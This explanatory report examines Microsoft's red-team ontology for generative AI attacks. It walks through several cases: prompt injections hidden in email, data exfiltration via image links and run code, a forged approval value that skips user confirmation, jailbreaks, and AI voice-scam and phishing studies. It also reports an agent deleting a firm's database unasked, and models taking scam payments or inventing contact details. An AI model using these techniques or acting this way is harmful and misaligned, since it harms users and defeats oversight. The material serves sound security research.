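# Modelling attacks on generative AI systems: actors, techniques, weaknesses and impacts

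## The five parts of an attack in Microsoft's ontology

Microsoft's AI Red Team tests AI products by imitating attackers and the ordinary users whom the products might harm. In January 2025 the team published an ontology for describing its findings. In computer science, an ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of thing in a field and the relations between them. Every finding has five parts: the system under test; the actor whose behaviour the testers imitate; the actor's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs); the weakness that makes the attack possible; and the impact, or resulting harm. The same five parts can describe both a criminal stealing documents through a chatbot and a chatbot upsetting a user who did nothing to provoke it.

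### Prompts, jailbreaks and injected instructions

A generative AI system produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It is built around a model, a program that derives its behaviour from statistical patterns in a very large body of data. Most chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which take in text and produce more text. The text a user types is called the prompt. Developers add their own standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the software around the model can add further material, such as a web page or an email. Microsoft (2025), in an explanation of its defences, says that the application joins this outside text to the user's request and passes the combined text to the model.

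Most people use AI models as part of larger software systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) describes chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents (systems that take actions with tools) as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software. Microsoft's copilots, the assistants in products such as Outlook, fit that description. They can search a user's mail and documents with the user's permissions, and some can act on what they find.

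Users and developers steer a model with ordinary language, and attackers can try to do the same. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Microsoft's account of attacks on AI guardrails describes results ranging from a chatbot that talks like a pirate to one that gives detailed instructions for illegal activities. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, and Microsoft also calls the method a user prompt injection attack or a direct prompt injection attack.

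In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in something that the system will read on the user's behalf, and the model follows them as if they were legitimate. White text on a white background can hide the instructions from a human reader, but a plain text file can carry them just as well. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* gives everyday examples of direct and indirect attacks: a user coaxes a customer service tool into being offensive, and an email assistant reveals confidential data because a message contained a hidden prompt.

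### From break-ins to harmful content

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), red teaming began in military war games and then moved into cybersecurity. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term. In an August 2023 post, Microsoft described a cyber red team's job as emulating real attackers and their tools, tactics and procedures to find risks and blind spots. These teams were mostly concerned with harm to the organisation that owned the system, such as the economic and reputational damage that Sinha and colleagues mention.

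With generative AI, Microsoft's testers began to look for harmful content as well as security holes, because a system's normal text or images can stereotype people or glorify violence without any break-in. They also started to play the part of users with no hostile purpose. When they tested the new Bing, the 2023 version of the search engine with a chatbot, they studied how an attacker might subvert it and what regular users might run into. SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, a commentary by the team's founder, describes such users as people who might unintentionally find new ways to make a system misbehave.

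Traditional software generally gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who breaks in once can expect to do it again. Generative models are probabilistic, so a prompt that fails on the first attempt may succeed on a later one. This difference affects how testers write up a result, and it led Microsoft to run several rounds of red teaming within the same operation.

All this combined kinds of testing that had been done separately. *Organization Matters* (2025) includes tests for cyber vulnerabilities, audits for discriminatory performance and checks for harmful outputs in AI red teaming. Sinha and colleagues compared the stages of testing reported in 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams, all taken from an earlier systematic review. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system, analysing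 its vulnerabilities or exploiting its conventional software. A team that did both kinds of testing could hardly adopt either field's reporting format unchanged.

### The team and its scheme

Microsoft established the AI Red Team in 2018. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026) names Ram Shankar Siva Kumar as its founder. The team's early publications mainly catalogued failures. In 2019 it listed the failure modes of AI systems at the time. Microsoft recalled in April 2025 that the team had worked with the US research organisation MITRE and eleven other organisations in 2020 to compile a matrix of security failures, which has since become MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The team's work on harmful content grew with the arrival of chatbots. Before Microsoft released Bing Chat, dozens of specialists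 in security and "responsible AI" (Microsoft's label for principles such as fairness and safety) spent hundreds of hours probing it.

The ontology's vocabulary was in place by 2024. In *AIRT Wrapped*, a talk at the BruCON security conference that year, Bryan looked back on hundreds of findings, from data theft and remote code execution to misinformation, stereotypes and sexual content. One slide, headed "We learnt a new language", showed seven terms: actor, attack, TTPs, weakness, mitigation, impact and system. Five of them became the parts of a finding. The other two are "attack", which refers to the event as a whole, and "mitigation", which refers to the repair.

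The team published the finished version in January 2025 in a whitepaper, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 testing engagements, which it calls operations, on more than 100 products. Microsoft presented the ontology as a way to interpret and communicate both safety and security findings. The whitepaper applies it to five case studies, including one on an outdated component in a video-processing application and another on how chatbots respond to users in distress. All five come from the team's own operations, so they are good evidence that the ontology fits the work it was developed from, but much weaker evidence that it would suit a team with different products or responsibilities.

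According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, and its testing grew to 1.5 times the previous year's level.

### What each part means

The system is the end-to-end model or application under test. It can be a model alone, such as GPT-4, or a product that contains one. For Bing Chat, the entire search experience was in scope, so a fault in the surrounding software counted as much as a fault in the model.

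The actor is the person or group that the red team emulates, never the testers themselves. An actor's intent may be adversarial, like a scammer's, or benign, like a typical chatbot user's. The Hacker News reported that RAMPART, a tool Microsoft released in 2026 so that engineers can test AI agents during development, also covers both adversarial and benign issues.

TTPs describe what the actor does, at three levels of detail. A tactic is a high-level stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance. A technique is a method for completing an objective, such as a jailbreak. A procedure is the set of steps someone else would need to reproduce the attack. The team matches tactics and techniques where it can to entries in ATLAS and MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue for conventional cyberattacks.

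The weakness is the vulnerability or vulnerabilities in the system that make the attack possible. It is easy to confuse with a technique because people use phrases like "a prompt injection vulnerability" for both, but the ontology separates them. Injecting a prompt is a technique because it is something an actor does, while a model's difficulty in telling instructions from data is a weakness because it exists in the system whether or not anyone exploits it.

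The impact is the downstream harm. The whitepaper sorts impacts into security and safety, and Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, published three months later, defines both. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads or alters what they should not, or stops the system from working. A safety failure often harms users or society at large, for example when a system serves some users worse than others without being instructed to. The model's output can play a different role in each kind of finding. If a chatbot generates hate speech, the text is itself the impact, whereas a link to a criminal's website is one step towards an impact that may never happen.

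### How the parts connect

The whitepaper links these parts in a diagram. The team often uses several TTPs in a single attack, and these may exploit several weaknesses and create several impacts.

Bryan's talk describes a case of this kind. The target was an assistant that could send text messages but asked the user to confirm each one. The attacker sent deliberately faulty queries in languages with little training data, and the assistant leaked debugging information about its internal functions. By calling those functions in different ways, the attacker extracted the fixed value that represented the user's approval. A further injection supplied that value, so the assistant skipped the confirmation step, read data on the device and sent it to the attacker. The attack used at least two weaknesses, the leak of internal details and an approval that an attacker could forge. Neither would have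 been enough alone for this theft, so a report that allowed only one weakness would have left out part of the explanation.

A weakness may also need more than one mitigation. To defend against indirect prompt injection, for example, Microsoft hardens its system prompts, marks outside text so that the model can better separate it from the user's instructions, and runs a classifier that looks for malicious prompts. These defenses are probabilistic, so they make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule one out. Microsoft therefore assumes that some injections will get through, and also limits which data the assistant can reach, blocks known routes for sending data out, and requires the user's explicit consent for some actions. These further measures leave the weakness in the model but block ways for it to lead to an impact.

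The five parts leave out mitigation because Microsoft's red team is responsible for identifying risks, while the product teams have the resources to develop fixes. Engineers who were not there when the attack worked therefore have to be able to understand the finding, and the procedure gets much of its value from helping them do so. RAMPART extends this idea by turning what red teams learn into tests that engineers can rerun to reproduce an incident and check that a mitigation holds.

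### A scammer's email, part by part

The whitepaper illustrates the ontology with a hypothetical copilot that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions for the model to ignore its previous instructions and output a malicious link. When the user asks for a summary, the application passes the message to the model along with the request. The link then appears in the summary, where the user may click on it.

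| Part | What the red team records | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An LLM-based copilot that summarises the user's email |
| Actor | The person the team emulates, and that person's intent | A scammer, with adversarial intent |
| TTPs | Stages, methods and reproducible steps | An indirect prompt injection (XPIA), sent in an email and triggered by a request for a summary |
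| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | LLMs often struggle to tell system-level instructions from user data |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malware on the user's computer, depending on the link |

The natural entry for the tactic is "initial access", the stage at which an intruder first gets in. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, a June 2026 report on a year of testing AI agents, applies that term to instructions hidden in outside content and ranks them as the most reliable way in. The entry for the weakness is more open to dispute. "Often struggle" suggests a problem that better training might fix, whereas *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". On that view, every product that uses such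 a model has the weakness, and a red team that finds it in one copilot should expect to find it in others.

The impact is the least settled entry. When the summary appears on the screen, the injection has succeeded, but the scammer has not yet gained anything. Any harm depends on whether the user clicks the link and where it leads. Microsoft makes a similar distinction when it triages reports from outside researchers. Because all text in a model's input influences the output to some degree, Microsoft classes an indirect prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact on the user.

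Other versions of the attack depend on the victim in other ways. In Bryan's example, the hidden text instructs the copilot to search the victim's mail for references to a company merger and, if it finds any, to misspell the sign-off in the emails it drafts. The victim asks the copilot to draft a reply, overlooks the typo and sends the normal-looking message. The attacker learns from the typo that a merger is in the works, though this method leaks only a yes or a no.

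Some versions of the attack need no further action from the victim. Hidden instructions can make the copilot output an image whose web address contains the stolen data, and the browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image. A copilot with suitable tools can send the data out directly. These versions involve the same actor, weakness and injection technique as the scammer's link, but the procedure is different, which changes the likelihood of harm.

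The ontology has no separate entry for the victim. The actor is the person the red team imitates, here the scammer, so the victim's click or press of the send button has to go into the procedure or the description of the impact. A careful tester will include it because a product team needs to know whether a warning to users could stop the attack, and often it could not. In several of the operations behind the June 2026 report, testers built complete attacks that began with outside content, needed no human action after someone had started the agent, and ended in stolen data or movement to other systems.

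## The system: attacks on it, through it and with it

In the email example, the language model treated a scammer's text as an instruction, but the application fetched the message and the user's mailbox held any data worth stealing. A tester with access only to the language model would have missed most of the attack. The ontology's system entry therefore covers the whole product, not only the model.

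### Where the system ends

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the whitepaper that introduced the ontology, divides the products Microsoft has tested into "models" and "systems". Models typically sit on a cloud endpoint, an address to which other software sends requests. Systems build models into copilots, plugins and other apps and features. "System" has a narrower meaning here than in the ontology, where a model on its own can also be the system. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, so about three quarters were systems in this narrower sense.

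Bryan distinguished three kinds of testing by the parts of this software they examine. "Full stack" testing covers the application, the model, the storage and the infrastructure, and relies on traditional security skills. "Prompt injection" testing focuses on the product's inputs and outputs, mostly to find responsible AI harms. The label is broader than the attack of the same name, since it covers many ways of causing a failure through the input. "Adversarial machine learning" testing examines the application, its inputs and its outputs with specialist methods, such as calculating an input that will push a model towards a chosen answer.

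One of Bryan's examples shows how an attack can depend on the parts around the model. The target was a language model with a memory feature, in a system that also had an output classifier to filter the model's replies. The attacker used a jailbreak to ask for the last ten prompts, then had the model store them in a variable and write code that would post the variable to the attacker's server. When the attacker asked for the code's output, the system ran the code and the prompts left the company's network. Testing the model alone could have found the jailbreak, but the theft also required a memory, permission to run code and an internet connection.

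Some attacks exploit the system around the model rather than the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who worked out the content of encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot from the lengths of the pieces in which they were sent. Safety training would not have helped, because the flaw was in how the service transmitted data.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to analyse the system as it actually operates, not the simplified version in the design documents. They need to know which outside data the product takes in, how it assembles the prompt, which tools it can call and where a person has to approve an action. Many teams find that failures are more likely in the gaps between components, where control is "implicit rather than enforced", than at the obvious boundaries. The forged approval in Bryan's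 text-message attack fits that description. A system entry that gives only a product's name would omit such gaps, so a useful entry also lists the connections and permissions in place during testing.

### What the model can do and where people use it

The model's capabilities determine which attacks are worth trying. Larger models can often read base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so an attacker may be able to hide a malicious instruction in it. This attack fails on a small model that cannot decode the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues call such a model "capability constrained" and consider testing it with advanced encodings probably a waste of resources. Similarly, a small model with only rudimentary knowledge of chemical or biological weapons may not need a test for that risk. However, the rest of the system can remove a model's constraints. If an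 application gives a small model a tool for decoding text, the base64 attack becomes worth testing again.

New kinds of input can also create new ways to attack a system. In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts images as well as text. The model usually refused requests for illegal content in the text prompt, but often complied when the team wrote malicious instructions across an image.

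A model's ability to follow instructions makes it useful but may also help an attacker. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Phi-3, a family of Microsoft language models, they found that the larger models were generally better at following users' instructions. They suggest that this may also make those models more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are carefully written instructions. The mechanism is plausible, and Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling also warns that training models to be helpful and compliant makes them easier to manipulate. But the link remains a hypothesis, because the whitepaper gives no jailbreak success rates for Phi-3 models of different sizes.

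The harm an attack could do depends on where a model is used as well as on its capability, so even an old or modest model can do serious damage. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare two uses of the same LLM, as a creative writing assistant and as a tool for summarising patient records, and judge the medical use much riskier. They do not spell out the reasons, but mistakes and leaks could both do more harm there. A writer can delete an allergy that the model invents for a character, but a doctor may prescribe the wrong drug if the model leaves a real allergy out of a patient's summary. The medical tool also handles confidential records, which an injected instruction could expose. The model and its weaknesses are identical in both products, so a report that named only the model would not show the medical team how urgent the problem is.

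### Target, route or tool

The ontology has no separate entry for the system's role in an attack, although that role differs sharply among the whitepaper's examples. In an attack on the system, the system is the target. One case study concerns a video-processing application that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server access internal resources on the attacker's behalf. The flaw did not involve the generative model. Bryan's list of threats includes other attacks on the system, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data or running up the owner's bill for computing power.

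An attack through the system uses it to reach the user, as the scammer's email does. The scammer needs no account on the copilot and may never see its output. Such an attack usually includes an attack on the system too, because the injected text has to redirect the model before it can affect the user.

In an attack with the system, the attacker is the user and the target is someone outside it. Some familiar defences do not work in this case. Asking the user to confirm each action can stop instructions injected through an email from sending data out, but a user who is running a scam will confirm the actions. Limiting the model's access to the user's files does not help either, because the attacker is not trying to steal them. The developer can still train the model to refuse, filter its output or watch for suspicious accounts, but each of these requires a way to tell fraudulent requests from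 honest ones.

### A scam with a jailbroken model

The whitepaper's second case study is an attack with the system. Microsoft's team wanted to know whether a state-of-the-art LLM could persuade people to take risks, and whether readily available tools could turn it into an automated scammer. They wrote a prompt that assured the model no harm would come to users and described several persuasion tactics. They then connected the model to software that turns its text into natural-sounding speech and the listener's speech into text.

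| Part | Entry in the scam case |
|---|---|
| System | A state-of-the-art LLM |
| Actor | A scammer |
| TTPs | Access to the model through its programming interface; a jailbreak to evade its defences; the steps for writing the prompt and connecting the speech software |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training |
| Impact | Someone falls victim to a scam, with possible financial loss or identity theft |

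This is hardly a cyberattack on the system in the ordinary sense. The scammer uses the model through its normal interface, takes no confidential data from it and leaves it working for everyone else. The speech software works as its makers intended. The scammer defeats only the model's training to refuse. The team classifies the jailbreak as "defense evasion", a tactic from the catalogues of conventional attacks, and it is reasonable to call that step an attack on a safeguard. But the jailbreak is preparation for a fraud against someone else.

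The case is also hard to fit with the idea of an end-to-end system. The victim would be talking to a model and two speech programs that the scammer had joined together. If the system included all three, no single product team would be responsible for it. The testers name only the LLM as the system in the table and put the speech software in the procedure, which places the weakness where a developer can do something about it. MITRE ATT&CK approaches such cases from the attacker's side and lists AI tools among the capabilities an attacker can obtain.

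Scammers may not need the jailbreak. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten current models play the seller in a common marketplace fraud, in which the buyer pays a delivery fee for a free item that never arrives. The instructions told the model to get the buyer to send money for delivery, discourage collection in person and accept payment only through certain apps, but did not use the word "scam". Each model held 120 conversations with simulated buyers, played by the same model, who ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, or 61%.

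The results varied widely between models. Grok refused every time, while Claude Opus usually stayed in the role but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery. Kimi invented a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer, who wanted evidence of a person they could trace, and received the money in all 16. In 133 conversations, a model identified the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but still took the payment. These differences under the same instructions support the whitepaper's choice of safety training as the weakness. They also show that the jailbreak, the only step in the TTPs entry that resembles an attack on the system, could be removed. Because Squire used simulated buyers, it measured whether models would run the scam but not whether people would fall for it.

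### Tests on people

The whitepaper describes its scam system as a proof of concept and gives no success rate with human listeners. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system built from GPT-4-Turbo, commercial speech software and a telephone service. The model's safeguards blocked the first prompt, which openly called for deception, but not a later one that told the model to play a character with a genuine need for the information. The researchers recruited 240 people to act as employees of a fictitious company and take calls from the system. It extracted sensitive information from 52% of them, including 77% of those who had received no warning about such calls and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. Because the company was fictitious, participants had less reason to protect its secrets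 than real employees would, and the researchers caution against applying the percentages directly to the real world.

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam scenarios and also interviewed 12 people. A survey of this size can compare many voices and scripts, but a recording cannot adapt to the listener's doubts as a live caller can.

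Some frauds depend on weeks of friendly conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers exchanged text messages for seven days with two partners, a human and an AI agent posing as one. On the last day, each partner recommended a different harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18%. That gap amounts to about six people, and some of it could reflect the difference in apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. The volunteers also gave the AI higher trust scores, which is consistent with its greater success, but the experiment is too small to establish how much more persuasive such an agent would be in a real scam.

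The success rate was lower in a more realistic test using email. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers who had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked on a link. The link led to an explanation of the study, so the result doesn't show how many would have gone on to hand over money. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison.

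The strongest comparison of AI with skilled humans comes from charity fundraising rather than fraud. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, while a control group chatted about an unrelated subject. Among 2,888 people, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. In related experiments on political opinions, the AI was also more persuasive than elite debaters, but its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds. A phone call imposes a similar limit, so the AI's advantage in text may not carry over to Microsoft's speaking scammer.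 In the political experiments, inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones, which is more troubling for fraud than for charity.

Outside the laboratory, AI is already used in many scams, although it does not necessarily run them. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the FBI counted 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025. The methods include fake profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents, so the total does not show how often an AI conversed with the victim.

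Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, and senior staff still handled the final extraction of money. The insiders named cost as the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were cheaper than access to the models. In Squire's later simulations, both sides of the chat together cost about 2.5 cents per payment. However, the simulated buyers usually paid by the third turn, whereas the compounds' workers spend weeks or months on a single victim.

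## The actor: attackers, ordinary users and software agents

The scammer in Microsoft's experiment needed access to a model and readily available speech software, while the scammer in the email example needed only the victim's address. The ontology describes both as scammers with adversarial intent, but a product team would need different defences against each.

### What attackers can reach and what they know

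*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by access and knowledge. The simplest attacker it describes can only send prompts and read the replies. This attacker may know the product's model family but cannot see the system prompt or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Such attackers typically use jailbreaks. Developers can respond by training the model to refuse, filtering its output and limiting how many requests each user can send. A more persistent attacker sends many queries and uses each reply to improve the next query. The volume of queries can reveal the attacker, so developers can also look for unusual patterns of use.

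An attacker who plants content, as the scammer does in the email example, controls a web page, PDF, email or code repository that the system may read. Limiting requests gives little protection, because the request comes from an innocent person. The developer has to track where each piece of text came from, restrict which sources the system reads and keep its permissions to a minimum.

A supply-chain attacker tampers with something that goes into the product, such as a model file, a software package or a plug-in, and may do so before the product has any users. Natanzi and Tang also list people who can influence a model's training data, people who supply data or updates for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and insiders with privileged access to logs, prompts or settings. One attacker can fit several of these descriptions. Someone might send prompts, then plant a web page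 for an agent to find, and use the agent's response to gain further access.

The ontology records the actor's intent but not any of this. Two of the whitepaper's five case studies label the actor an "adversarial user". One of these users wrote instructions across an image, and the other built the video file that exploited FFmpeg. Building the video file takes far more skill, but a reader has to infer that from the TTPs. None of the five cases involves an insider or a supply-chain attacker, so they don't show how well the ontology describes either.

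An attacker's access also affects which tests are realistic. Gradient-based attacks, which calculate a harmful input from the model's internal workings, typically need full access to the model, and most commercial systems do not provide it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point to earlier research on phishing web pages whose makers had evaded a detector with simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a logo. A red team that assumes full access may spend its time on attacks that only an insider could carry out, unless the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

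### The argument for testing ordinary users

Bullwinkel and colleagues give three reasons for testing how systems behave with benign users as well as attackers. Systems can fail and cause harm without anyone intending it. Harmful content is "probably worse" when an ordinary user triggers it than when an attacker triggers the same content. And most research on AI safety assumes an attacker, so it overlooks these failures.

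There is good evidence that harm occurs without intent. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling describes several kinds of accidental misuse, none of which requires a jailbreak. People may overestimate a system and treat its output as expert judgement, use it in a setting it wasn't designed for, or assume it has safeguards it lacks. They may also accept a wrong answer because the product makes errors hard to spot, which Microsoft calls overreliance. A doctor who trusts a patient summary that omits an allergy could be making any of these mistakes.

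In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the agent was working on a routine task and that the cloud provider's software let a single command erase everything without confirmation. An older backup survived, but it lacked three months of records. The founder had an obvious interest in how people saw the incident, and the model's later explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. But even on a sceptical reading, the company lost data without an attacker.

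In the whitepaper, Bullwinkel and colleagues give no reasons for their claim that harmful output is "probably worse" for an ordinary user, but at least two reasons support it. First, a user who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story and gets a racist joke did not choose to see one, unlike someone who jailbreaks the chatbot to make it write one. Second, there are far more ordinary users. Microsoft notes in its guidance that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users all over the world.

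If a chatbot gives out working instructions for making a chemical weapon, the harm depends almost entirely on the reader's intent. A student who receives them by accident while revising for an exam will most likely do nothing with them, whereas someone who jailbroke the model to get them may want to use them. It is therefore reasonable to treat accidental exposure as probably worse than a deliberate jailbreak when the content hurts the person who reads it, such as abuse or encouragement to self-harm, but not when it hurts other people once the reader acts on it.

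A defender of the claim could answer that if an innocent question produces the instructions, an attacker will not need a jailbreak either. The student's conversation would then reveal a more serious weakness in the system than a successful jailbreak would. This is a good reason to treat the finding as urgent. However, it concerns how easily anyone can get the content, not how much harm the content does in the student's hands. The risk still comes from an attacker who might ask the same question.

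Self-harm does not fit neatly on either side. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested general-purpose models on prompts about self-harm and eating disorders, some of which included an innocent-sounding reason for asking. Three of the models gave harmful responses to 8.2% to 12.7% of the prompts on suicide and self-harm, and to 35.1% to 40.1% of those on eating disorders. A person at risk might well invent an innocent-sounding reason. They would then be deliberately getting around a safeguard, like the whitepaper's adversarial user, but a record that said only "adversarial" would omit the more important fact that they were also the person in danger.

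The whitepaper's claim that most research assumes an attacker was plausible in January 2025, although the whitepaper gives no count. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise tests of computer-use agents for mostly covering malicious requests and injected instructions. They also list several earlier studies of harm from innocent requests, so the gap is closing.

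Testing with benign users would be justified even if the same output were no worse for an ordinary user than for an attacker. It is enough that people come to harm in this way and that there is some reason to think tests with attackers will miss it. Ding and colleagues found that agents did the damage much less often when harmless instructions were rewritten as openly malicious ones. A product can therefore refuse a hostile request and still cause the same harm for a user who asks innocently.

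### A user in distress

In the whitepaper's third case study, testers played distressed users of a chatbot, including one who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental health advice and one who expressed an intent to self-harm.

| Part | Entry in the distress case |
|---|---|
| System | An LLM-based chatbot |
| Actor | A distressed user |
| TTPs | Access to the model through its programming interface; "Defense Evasion" by roleplaying; conversations of several turns in which the user expresses distress |
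| Weakness | Improper safety training |
| Impact | Possible harm to the user's mental health and wellbeing |

The TTPs entry is an odd description of a distressed user. Someone who tells a chatbot about depressive thoughts is not trying to evade its defences and would be better off if those defences worked. Role-playing describes what the tester does, not what the user does.

The whitepaper defines the actor as the person the red team emulates, but the TTPs as those "leveraged by AIRT", meaning the team itself. On that reading, the record is consistent with the definitions. The difference rarely matters for a hostile actor, because a tester imitating a scammer does much the same things as the scammer. With a benign user, the tester's methods can have little in common with the user's behaviour.

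The reply shows that the entry is permissible, but it can still mislead. Product engineers who read "Defense Evasion" may conclude that the failure takes deliberate effort and give it too low a priority. The label is doubtful even for the testers, since a message about suicidal thoughts is the kind of input a chatbot's safeguards exist to handle. The record of the gender-bias case, whose actor is an average user, lists no evasion, so the team could have left it out here too. Marking the steps in the procedure that an ordinary user would take would prevent the confusion.

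Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how well the chatbots responded. The team was still writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to help testers tell acceptable from risky behaviour.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also cites a survey of 2,000 UK adults, 37% of whom had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 66% found it beneficial, while 11% said it had given them harmful information about suicide. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide would avoid some of that harm but would also withdraw help that many people valued.

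A test for this kind of failure therefore has to look for what is missing from a reply as well as for forbidden content. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation, revised an AI-drafted list of what a good reply should do, and weighted each item. Three AI models judged the replies against the list. The best of the tested models satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%.

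The models were much better at avoiding harm than at giving help. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for a harmless response but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one source of help or safety step that the clinicians had specified, though in most of these it still offered some route to human help. A red team that checked only for dangerous statements would have passed many inadequate replies.

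The way a user reveals distress can make an even larger difference. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asked for help with everyday tasks over 21 messages and mentioned five warning signs. In one version of each scenario, all five came in the last message, and in the other they came one at a time throughout the conversation. Two of the support workers decided what kind of response each version called for, and their expectations hardly differed between versions.

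The models responded differently when the signs were spread out. Over more than 7,400 conversations with six models, GPT-5.5 met the support workers' standard 59% of the time when the signs came together and 3% when they were spread out. Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick also met it in 3% to 6% of the spread-out conversations. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 68% to 59%.

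The standard was demanding. GPT-5.5 at least suggested that the user seek support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers usually expected a firmer response. Another Claude model graded the replies, so the Claude models' lead might reflect bias, although one of the researchers checked 80 replies and agreed closely with its grades. The tests also ran without the system prompts and safety filters that finished products add, so they are better evidence about the models than about the apps people use.

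A red team's finding is not reproducible if it describes the actor only as a "distressed user". The person in both versions has the same troubles, but a tester who stated them all at once could report that a model was fairly safe even though the model would miss most people who mention their problems in passing. The procedure has to record how the user revealed the distress, and over how many messages.

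The product matters as well. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) covers 960 conversations of 20 turns between simulated suicidal users and six products, including companion apps, which provide an artificial friend or partner. In one example, a companion app failed to recognise an active crisis and made no referral, while a general-purpose model assessed the immediate risk and gave local crisis contacts. One example cannot show how common this difference is, but it is a reason to test the finished app even when the model inside it has performed well in tests.

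### Damage on harmless instructions

An agent may act before the user can intervene, whereas a chatbot's user can still decide what to do with a bad answer. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), a study with co-authors from Microsoft's AI Red Team, gave nine models control of a computer and 90 tasks to complete. In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that would tidy a folder. There were two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, deleting all the files.

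Across the nine models, agents showed an intention to do something undesirable in 80.8% of the tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Two small models completed far fewer of these actions than the others, mostly because they were less capable rather than more cautious. The researchers had refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents cause damage in daily use. Some of the instructions were also contradictory, such as a request to improve security by turning off the firewall.

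Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched more systematically for harm arising from innocent requests. For their main tests, they kept only tasks that agents had completed without harm in repeated trial runs. Software then reworded the requests, keeping them plausible and innocent, until the agent did something unsafe or the attempts ran out. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search produced unsafe behaviour from up to 72.5% of 109 starting points in operating-system tasks, and from up to 60.8% of 194 in tasks that involved several applications. Human reviewers confirmed about four in five of the failures they checked.

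These rates show that some innocent requests lead to bad outcomes and that a determined tester can find them. A real user would arrive at the same wording only by chance. As in the distress case, a record of the finding should separate the tester's search from the request a user might make.

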